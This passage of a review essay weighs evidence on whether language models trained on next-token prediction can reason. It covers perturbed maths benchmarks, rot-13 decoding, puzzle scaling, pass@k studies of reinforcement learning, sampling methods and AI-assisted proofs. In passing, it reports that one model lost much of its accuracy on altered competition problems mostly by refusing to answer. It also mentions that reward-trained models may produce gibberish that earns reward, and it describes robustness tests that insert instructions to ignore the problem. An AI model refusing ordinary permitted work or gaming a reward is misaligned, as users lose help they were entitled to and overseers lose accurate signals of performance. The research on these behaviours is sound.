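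They also noticed that the new problems could involve harder arithmetic. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that with smaller numbers, Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic in this problem correctly would rise from 82.1 to 86.6 percent. The model's score on the whole test had fallen by 5.9 points, so if other templates are similar, arithmetic errors could explain much of the decline.

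In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that their critics misdescribe how a reasoner answers questions. A student who can do grade-school problems but not high-school ones will score ten every time on a test with ten of each, so they argue that it would be misleading to say the student has a 50 percent chance on each question. They also argue that someone who truly understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change, which Gemma 2 sometimes failed to do. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

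The reply fairly states the formal standard of reasoning, under which names make no difference. A model can fall short of that standard and still solve most new problems, and people make careless mistakes too. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would very rarely make such mistakes on problems this easy, but they didn't test people.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Changing the names and numbers had a significant effect on 8 of the models. The numbers in the new problems were larger on the whole, and controlling for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8.

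Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out why these eight models were affected. For Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. The smallest Gemma model, with two billion weights, no longer showed the effect when it had to list the known quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. The researchers found only two models for which they had no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. All eight models were small, and the researchers caution that confirming these causes would require looking inside the networks.

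### Whether the clause was really irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant clause lowered every model's score by more than chance can explain, and considered this the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning. But the clause itself is questionable. People usually have a reason for mentioning that five kiwis are small, so a reader might assume that the small ones shouldn't count.

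*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Across all the new problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each added clause could reasonably affect the answer, and rated the clause clearly irrelevant in only 117 of 945 problems. On those 117, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could easily be due to chance.

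The post presents this as a sign that the original findings no longer apply to the best models. But it tested the version of GPT-4o that was available when Apple's paper came out, and that version had lost about 32 points in Apple's test. If it loses almost nothing when the clauses are clearly irrelevant, the original loss probably came more from the clauses than from the limits of 2024 models.

The filtering has a weakness, though, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and it may be confused by the same clauses as the models being tested. One clause it rejected was that an item had a different price last month. Most people would ignore this if asked about the price now. In Apple's test, o1-preview made this kind of mistake when asked what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. It took 10 percent off the current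 prices, which is hard to defend as a reasonable reading. When Claude Opus judged the clauses instead, it often disagreed with the first model about borderline cases, but the drops were still too small to distinguish from chance. Human judges would provide a better test.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, including rewording them, adding typos and inserting irrelevant sentences. The scores below are percentages that give more weight to heavily altered problems.

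| Model | Unaltered | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences still hurt the performance of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, but had little effect on the two stronger models from 2025. All four models did worse when the prompt included instructions that conflicted with the task, such as a command to ignore the problem.

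The results on one group of questions fit the critics' view better. Golsefid rewrote some problems so that they had no answer. When essential information was missing, the models pointed this out more than 90 percent of the time. When the premise was impossible, as it would be if someone ate 12 of their 8 apples, three of the four models noticed only 7 or 8 percent of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and gave a number. Such problems look like ordinary ones, and the models continued them as if they were. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this. The fourth model, Phi-4-mini, noticed 47 percent of the time even though it was the weakest at ordinary problems, so the result doesn't depend simply on ability.

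Results on harder problems vary by model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, including encoding and reversing the text. On average, accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because that model refused to answer. Open-weight models did much worse, and some scored zero on certain alterations.

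*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) is closer to a test of formal reasoning. It uses a simple form of the satisfiability problem that can be solved by fast methods and in which each condition involves two variables, as in "A or not B". Reordering the conditions, renaming the variables or adding irrelevant conditions leaves the logic unchanged, but these changes sharply altered the accuracy of several models trained to reason. Models could also correctly say that a problem had a solution without giving a valid one. These models fall short of formal reasoning by Højer's measure, under which a formal reasoner's predictions should barely change when a problem is rewritten.

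### Predicting errors from the training task

Most researchers who run these tests look for failures first and then try to explain them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead use the training task to predict which questions will be hard for a model. They borrow the method from the study of animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year, has to find them months later, so one would expect it to remember places well. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried seeds.

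Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the question to have a smaller effect. They expected all three effects even in tasks with one definite answer, where probability should not matter.

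Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which here says that

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

Suppose the input is a coded message and the output is the decoded sentence. Only one sentence fits the code, so the first factor on the right should be 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other, and the second factor shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates these values. If its first factor is 0.98 for the correct sentence and 0.02 for a similar wrong one that is 100 times as likely to occur in English, the products are in the ratio 0.98 to 2, and the model assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does.

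They tested this with rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

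The difference is smaller per word than per sentence. These scores correspond to decoding about 93 and 80 percent of the words correctly, if each sentence has nine words, errors are independent, and one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. GPT-4 was therefore probably doing much of the decoding even when the sentences made no sense, with a bias towards likely text.

Other tasks showed similar effects. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was an unlikely one. It did better with rot-13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with the equally simple but much rarer rot-2. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

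McCoy and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that the training objective helps predict how a model will behave. Grzankowski and colleagues had objected that explanations from training are too general to predict what a model will get right or wrong, but McCoy and colleagues made such predictions and confirmed them. However, they also had to know what kinds of text are common in the training data. If people hid spoilers with rot-2 instead of rot-13, the same objective would presumably have produced a model that was better at rot-2.

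McCoy and colleagues also predict only that models will find these tasks difficult. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that models can't do them, and for that reason they mostly used simple prompts that didn't ask for intermediate steps. Their results therefore support the claim that next-token training leaves models with a bias towards likely text, but not the conclusion that models trained this way can't reason.

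A sequel, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems using a chain of thought. O1-preview did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. It scored 99.9 percent at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100 percent for ordinary acronyms. But its accuracy on the code still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. It also tended to write more tokens of reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

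When McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder, the model again did better on common tasks than on rare ones. For example, it sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The researchers suggest that this bias may come from generating each step of the chain of thought, from choosing between possible chains, or both. So reasoning training reduced the influence of next-token prediction without removing it.

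People have a similar bias. Someone reading smudged handwriting, for example, will often see the word they expect. A bias towards likely answers can cause a reasoner to make mistakes, but it doesn't show that a system isn't reasoning.

### People are bad at predicting tokens

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models using a modern form of Shannon's guessing game. In one experiment, people guessed the next token of a text from the web. In another, they judged how likely different continuations were, which allowed the researchers to estimate a human perplexity. In both, people did consistently worse than even relatively small models such as GPT-3 Ada. Since people reason better than these models, the results suggest that predicting text well and reasoning well are different skills.

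Those people could reason far better than Ada could. A system can therefore predict the next token better than people do without reasoning better than they do. This supports the critics' modest premise that a model can do well at next-token prediction without reasoning much. The result doesn't help them show that a model can't reason, because people can reason and are bad at next-token prediction.

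The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had not practised on billions of tokens. The overall score is also a poor measure of performance on the few tokens that require an inference, because those tokens contribute little to the loss.

### Puzzles that grow

Another way to test reasoning is to keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and make it larger. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping checkers, moving groups of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the models' moves.

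Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that long chains of thought delay this collapse but that the reasoning models eventually reach the same fundamental limits.

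The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least

2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes ten tokens, the fifteen-disk solution is more than 300,000 tokens long, too much for the models to write in one answer. A short program can produce the same moves, so a model might know the method perfectly well and still fail the test.

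The reply also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible. When the boat holds three people, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the scoring still counted a model as wrong for not solving it. The reply says the real question is whether tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing", and recommends checking that puzzles are solvable and accepting other forms of answer.

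These objections undermine the results for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain all the failures. Shojaee and colleagues report that one model could write the 31 moves needed for five disks but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. They suggest that the model may have seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training. That would fit McCoy's finding that models do better on common tasks.

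Small errors can also accumulate in a long answer. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and doesn't check its work would complete the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without error only 36 percent of the time. A model that can't reliably carry out a long procedure lacks a useful ability, but it may still be able to work out what the procedure is.

### Which training documents matter

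These tests try to rule out memorised answers by changing the questions. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked at the training data instead, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected the probability of a particular answer. They applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using documents sampled from the models' pretraining data and totalling 2.5 billion tokens.

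The researchers compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the most influential training documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others too, and many of these documents showed how to solve such problems with a formula or computer code.

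This is evidence against the view that the models look up answers to mathematical questions. The evidence is limited because influence functions are approximate and the answers might have appeared in training documents outside the sample. But the same sample did contain the answers to many of the factual questions, so the difference between the two kinds of question is informative.

The models may well have learned to imitate worked solutions, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues mean by pattern-matching. But as Kempt and Lavie point out, people also learn many of their methods by copying others. The remaining dispute is about how flexibly the model can use what it has learned, and adding an irrelevant clause or an impossible premise to a problem tests this better than changing the numbers.

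### When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that fragile performance can be evidence against an ability, but give several reasons for caution. One comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what someone can do in principle) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). A tired or distracted speaker may make a grammatical mistake despite knowing the grammar.

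Their example for language models is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which models often got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare this failure to a problem with eyesight.

The distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so each case needs independent evidence. To check whether tokens might explain why models did badly with coded messages, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. Both got more than 99 percent right, so not knowing the letters couldn't explain the errors. Phi-2's difficulty with new numbers, however, disappeared when a computer did its arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic caused the difficulty.

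People also fail in predictable ways, which is another reason for caution. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. Some users took this as proof that the models can't reason, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

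The comparison shows that someone who can reason can still make this kind of mistake. It doesn't show that models and people fail equally often or for the same reason. A person who is told to read the question again will usually notice the mistake about Moses, and a model that kept making it after several hints would be stronger evidence of an inability to reason. The number of failures also matters, as does whether they go away when the model has more time, a clearer question or a calculator.

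It is also hard to say how different a new question has to be. A model might answer a question with only the names changed because it saw the original in training, but it might fail a very different question for reasons other than the logic. People's performance also depends on how a problem is presented and whether they have seen similar ones, so they too would fail a test that required complete independence from past experience. Grzankowski and colleagues think that anyone using the robustness strategy should say in advance how much novelty they require and which features of human reasoning are essential to reasoning. Critics who require formal reasoning can point to the logic problems that models got wrong after a change of variable names, but those who require only correct answers to new problems would have to explain why GPT-5.4 lost just 3 percent on altered competition problems.

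## What later training adds, and what deployed systems have done

The models that did best on altered problems had all had further training after next-token prediction. This suggests a quick objection to the argument from the training objective, namely that its premise is out of date. Kelsey Piper made this objection in The Argument and illustrated it with the base version of GPT-2, an early model. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", it wrote about a letter from a Mrs. Taylor. Chatbots answer such questions because of their post-training, which Piper credits with almost all the intelligent behaviour we see from AI.

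The comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training because, as Piper acknowledges, GPT-2 is also a very weak predictor by current standards. Piper also points out that a chatbot will write very surprising text on request. A good enough next-token predictor would do this too, even if it could only give the likeliest next token, because surprising text is a likely continuation of a request for it.

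The reader who told Piper that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution added that almost all the information in a finished model is already in the base model. That may well be true, but the model may still get its skill in using that information from later training. A chess player can learn the rules and a thousand famous games from books and still owe most of their strength to practice. The finished model does still write one token at a time, but a calculator could output its answers that way too. The training stages also overlap. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, with no outside checker, which is close to training on prediction again.

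The reply also creates a problem for the critic. If a finished model reasons and got most of that ability from its base model, then next-token prediction produced a reasoner. If the ability came from later training, then "trained to predict the next token" omits the training that produced it. The critic can still deny that either model reasons, but can't establish that by pointing to the training objective.

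### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out how much a base model can already do, researchers often let it try each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the easier problem in 30 percent of its attempts and the harder one in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the harder one. The table gives pass@k for the whole test, in percent.

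| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 16 | 64 | 50 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 50 |

The training has made the model much more useful to anyone who asks only once, but the model no longer solves a problem it used to solve occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the larger base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude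 that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. After training, its single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

A model that tries a problem hundreds of times may get it right by luck. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model had solved. They found the same crossover in programming,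 where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, but in those experiments the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think that lucky answers distort the comparison much more than this. They counted a correct answer only if its reasoning was also valid, and had another language model judge each solution several times. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5 stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier tests and absent on Minerva.

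Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers alone can improve reasoning. If half of a model's solutions are valid, and valid ones reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 30 percent, the average reward is 0.6. Training favours attempts that beat the average, so overall it favours valid reasoning. But when the researchers repeated a training run of this kind, many of the model's solutions still contained mistakes, even after it had learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time.

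The two studies' results on the AIME differ. In Yue's check of a few hard problems from 2024, the base model produced valid solutions to five and the trained model to four. The sample was tiny, and Wen's judge was a model with 8 billion weights that sometimes gave contradictory judgments. But both teams found that base models sometimes write valid solutions to hard problems. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution, though not within 1,024 attempts. So next-token prediction had already taught these models something about solving the problems, even if they rarely succeeded.

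### Problems that no attempt solves

Reinforcement learning has trouble adding to what a model can solve because it usually compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which they gave each model about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, with solutions from a stronger model, and followed this with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, most of which had already had some post-training.

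Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could solve more problems after training on a stronger model's long solutions. Such training normally uses next-token prediction, so these models had been limited by the text they were trained on rather than by the objective. The stronger model's skill may, however, come in large part from reinforcement learning.

Results also depend on the task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning widened the range of questions a model could answer when each search had to build on the one before, while training on expert examples narrowed it. Reinforcement learning made no difference on plain mathematics problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the wider question unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already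 do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence.

### Drawing more from a base model by sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model on solutions it already favours, a different way of choosing tokens might do the same without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete text to a power, which increases the advantage of probable texts over improbable ones.

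Sharpening the probabilities of complete texts differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the openings are weighted by the squares of their probabilities, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second is more likely. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is more likely. The method therefore favours openings that lead to one very probable solution over openings that lead to many less probable ones.

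Nobody can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate this. Their program writes part of a solution, picks a random point in it, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the model's probabilities for the two. The program uses no information about whether an answer is right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics with 7 billion weights.

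| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The new method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement, so the model was much more capable than ordinary sampling had suggested. The method takes much more computation because it generates about nine times as many tokens, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a much faster version that did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

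Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on harder problems, from AIME, with Qwen3 base models and found no consistent improvement over simpler sampling. They then tried several ways of helping the 4-billion-weight base model. In the most successful, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever its most probable next token differed from that of the version trained by reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. The table shows the percentage of 120 problems solved in a single attempt.

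| How the model wrote its solution | Solved |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at about 4 percent of tokens | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

The base model wrote about 96 percent of the tokens and got about 90 percent of the benefit of reinforcement learning. This fits the view that the base model can already do most of the reasoning. But in a 6,000-token solution, the other 4 percent is about 240 tokens, and each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. Similarly, a chess amateur who played a grandmaster's move at every critical moment might win a game they could never have won alone. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it made the base model perform worse.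 The trained model must therefore have learned something about when to check.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained one both scored about 61 percent. The combination scored 67.5 percent, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own results after many attempts suggest, but they don't take it as proof that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

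### Why a trained model can solve fewer problems

Researchers have usually blamed reinforcement learning when a model, given many attempts at each problem, solves fewer problems than it did before. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same loss after fine-tuning on worked solutions, which trains the model to predict the next token. They trace the loss to "forks in the road", places where a solution takes one of several plausible paths with no reason given.

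They tested this with a version of the path-star task in which the model calculates a variable's value by following a chain of definitions. When the worked solutions started from the centre of the graph, the model had to choose a branch without any explanation of why that branch was right. As training continued, its score on a single attempt improved, but its score on many attempts rose and then fell. By the end, it was very confident in its choice of branch even when it was wrong. When the solutions started from the goal, which left no branch to choose, the model did almost perfectly. Adding a short reason for each choice also prevented the fall in the score on many attempts.

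Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with grade-school mathematics. They trained models on solutions written half in ordinary language and half in computer code. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, the models came to use only one kind for each problem, and they solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. The decline was small when each problem appeared with both kinds, although the overall mixture was the same.

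When the researchers made a model start its answers with different likely first tokens, it solved some of the problems it had stopped solving, so it had retained some of the missing solutions. The main experiments used models with only about half a billion or a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

### Building on rare worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues explain more exactly what reinforcement learning does. In their parity task, a model must say whether the number of 1s among 50 bits is odd. Most training texts give only the answer. The rest are long solutions that give the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on to the end. As in Malach's earlier parity example, the steps are easy to learn, but the direct answer is extremely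 hard to learn.

When a quarter of the training texts contained long solutions, the model wrote a correct long solution about a quarter of the time after next-token training and otherwise guessed, so about 62.5 percent of its answers were right. But when it always chose the most probable token, it did no better than chance, even after training on millions of texts.

Counting the texts explains why. If 250 of 1,000 training texts have long solutions, the other 750 give only the final answer. Every long solution starts with the parity of the first bit, which is the bit itself. The final answer also happens to equal the first bit in about 375 of the short texts. So among the texts that start with the first bit, 250 continue and about 375 stop. Stopping is therefore more probable after that bit, so the model stops there, and its answer is effectively a guess. Continuing would be more probable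 only if long solutions made up more than a third of the texts.

Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers. All of the long solutions are right, but only half of the short guesses are. If p is the share of long solutions before a round of training, the share afterwards is

2p / (1 + p).

Each round doubles the odds of a long solution, so one round raises the share from a quarter to 0.4, which is above a third. The model now writes out the whole solution when it chooses the most probable token, and gets the answer right. Even if only one text in 1,000 had contained a long solution, nine rounds would bring the share above a third.

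In the experiments, small transformers went from chance to 100 percent accuracy within a few rounds, and their answers grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for linear predictors, provided that long solutions aren't exponentially rare. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on grade-school problems, only 5 percent of which included worked steps. After next-token training, it performed well below a model trained with worked steps for every problem, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap.

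On this account, next-token prediction taught the model the whole method and reinforcement learning made the model use it, so both sides of the dispute about base models are partly right. However, the account assumes that the training text already contains complete, correct solutions, if only a few, so it can't easily explain how a model would find a method that nobody had written down. The paper lists the effect of faulty solutions as a question for later work.

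### Whether pretraining holds models back

In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), by contrast, suspect that next-token prediction on web text leaves models in a local minimum, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve. They also suspect that later reinforcement learning can't easily get models out of it. For example, a model trained on "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add.

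Han and colleagues' main comparison comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before practising by itself, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games, surpassed it. AlphaZero differed in other ways too, so they ran a controlled version on a small 9-by-9 board. A program that learned only from rewards won 66 percent of its games against one that had first imitated expert players and then learned from rewards. It won 92 percent when a stronger penalty kept the other program closer to its imitation of the experts.

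The penalty evidently caused much of the harm. Han and colleagues accept that both programs could end up playing equally well without it, given unlimited training. They argue that language models need such a penalty because otherwise they may learn to write gibberish that happens to earn a reward. But they consider it infeasible to train a language model from scratch by rewards alone, because with 40,000 possible tokens it would almost never write anything worth rewarding. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use very few tokens. The parity task shows the same difficulty on a small scale. A network that wrote 50 random bits would produce the correct long solution less than once in a quadrillion attempts, so without next-token training it would have had almost no correct long solutions to learn from.

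Han and colleagues also asked models to write simple programs in two deliberately obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. The models averaged 12 percent in one language and 29 percent in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, was far ahead of the rest in the first language but no better than GPT-4o in the second. These results show that the models of that time were poor at transferring what they knew, but not that next-token prediction was the cause, since all of them had been trained on it.

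Part of their complaint is about data. They say that most web text gives results without the reasoning behind them, and that a model would learn multiplication better from "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12" than from "3 × 4 = 12". A developer could address this by adding text that shows the reasoning to the data, without changing the training objective.

Developers now use earlier models to generate pretraining data for new ones. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes doing this, particularly for mathematics and code. The team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes generating trillions of tokens this way, including textbooks and questions with answers. Some of the models that generated this text had already been through post-training. Most of the experiments on base models described above used Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, so we can't infer from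 their results what a model would learn from human writing alone.

This may also be why "Alright" helped. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that describes the word as a cue from training data, so it may have led the base model to produce a kind of worked solution found in that data. Similarly, Wen and colleagues can't tell whether the Qwen2.5 base model solved the problems on easier tests or remembered them, because its exact training data aren't public.

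### New proofs

In 2026, AI systems settled problems whose solutions could not have been in anyone's training data. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

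On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks and also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

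These systems began training with next-token prediction and later solved new problems that required long proofs. Anyone who still thinks this training rules out reasoning must therefore mean more by "reasoning" than reaching correct conclusions on new problems. One form of the objection that errors accumulate also fails for systems that use Lean, because Lean detects mistakes and the system can then repair them.

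Lean confirms that each step of the finished proof follows from the rules, as the formal standard of reasoning requires. It doesn't record how anyone found the steps. The same file could come from a system that followed a chain of argument or from one that tried an enormous number of guesses and kept those that passed. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, at least until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

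The proofs also don't show which stage of training made them possible. To find out, someone would have to test the same model on the same problem before and after its later training, as in the pass@k studies. Even then, a base model that could find such a proof once in a million attempts would look the same as one that couldn't find it at all, unless someone ran the million attempts.
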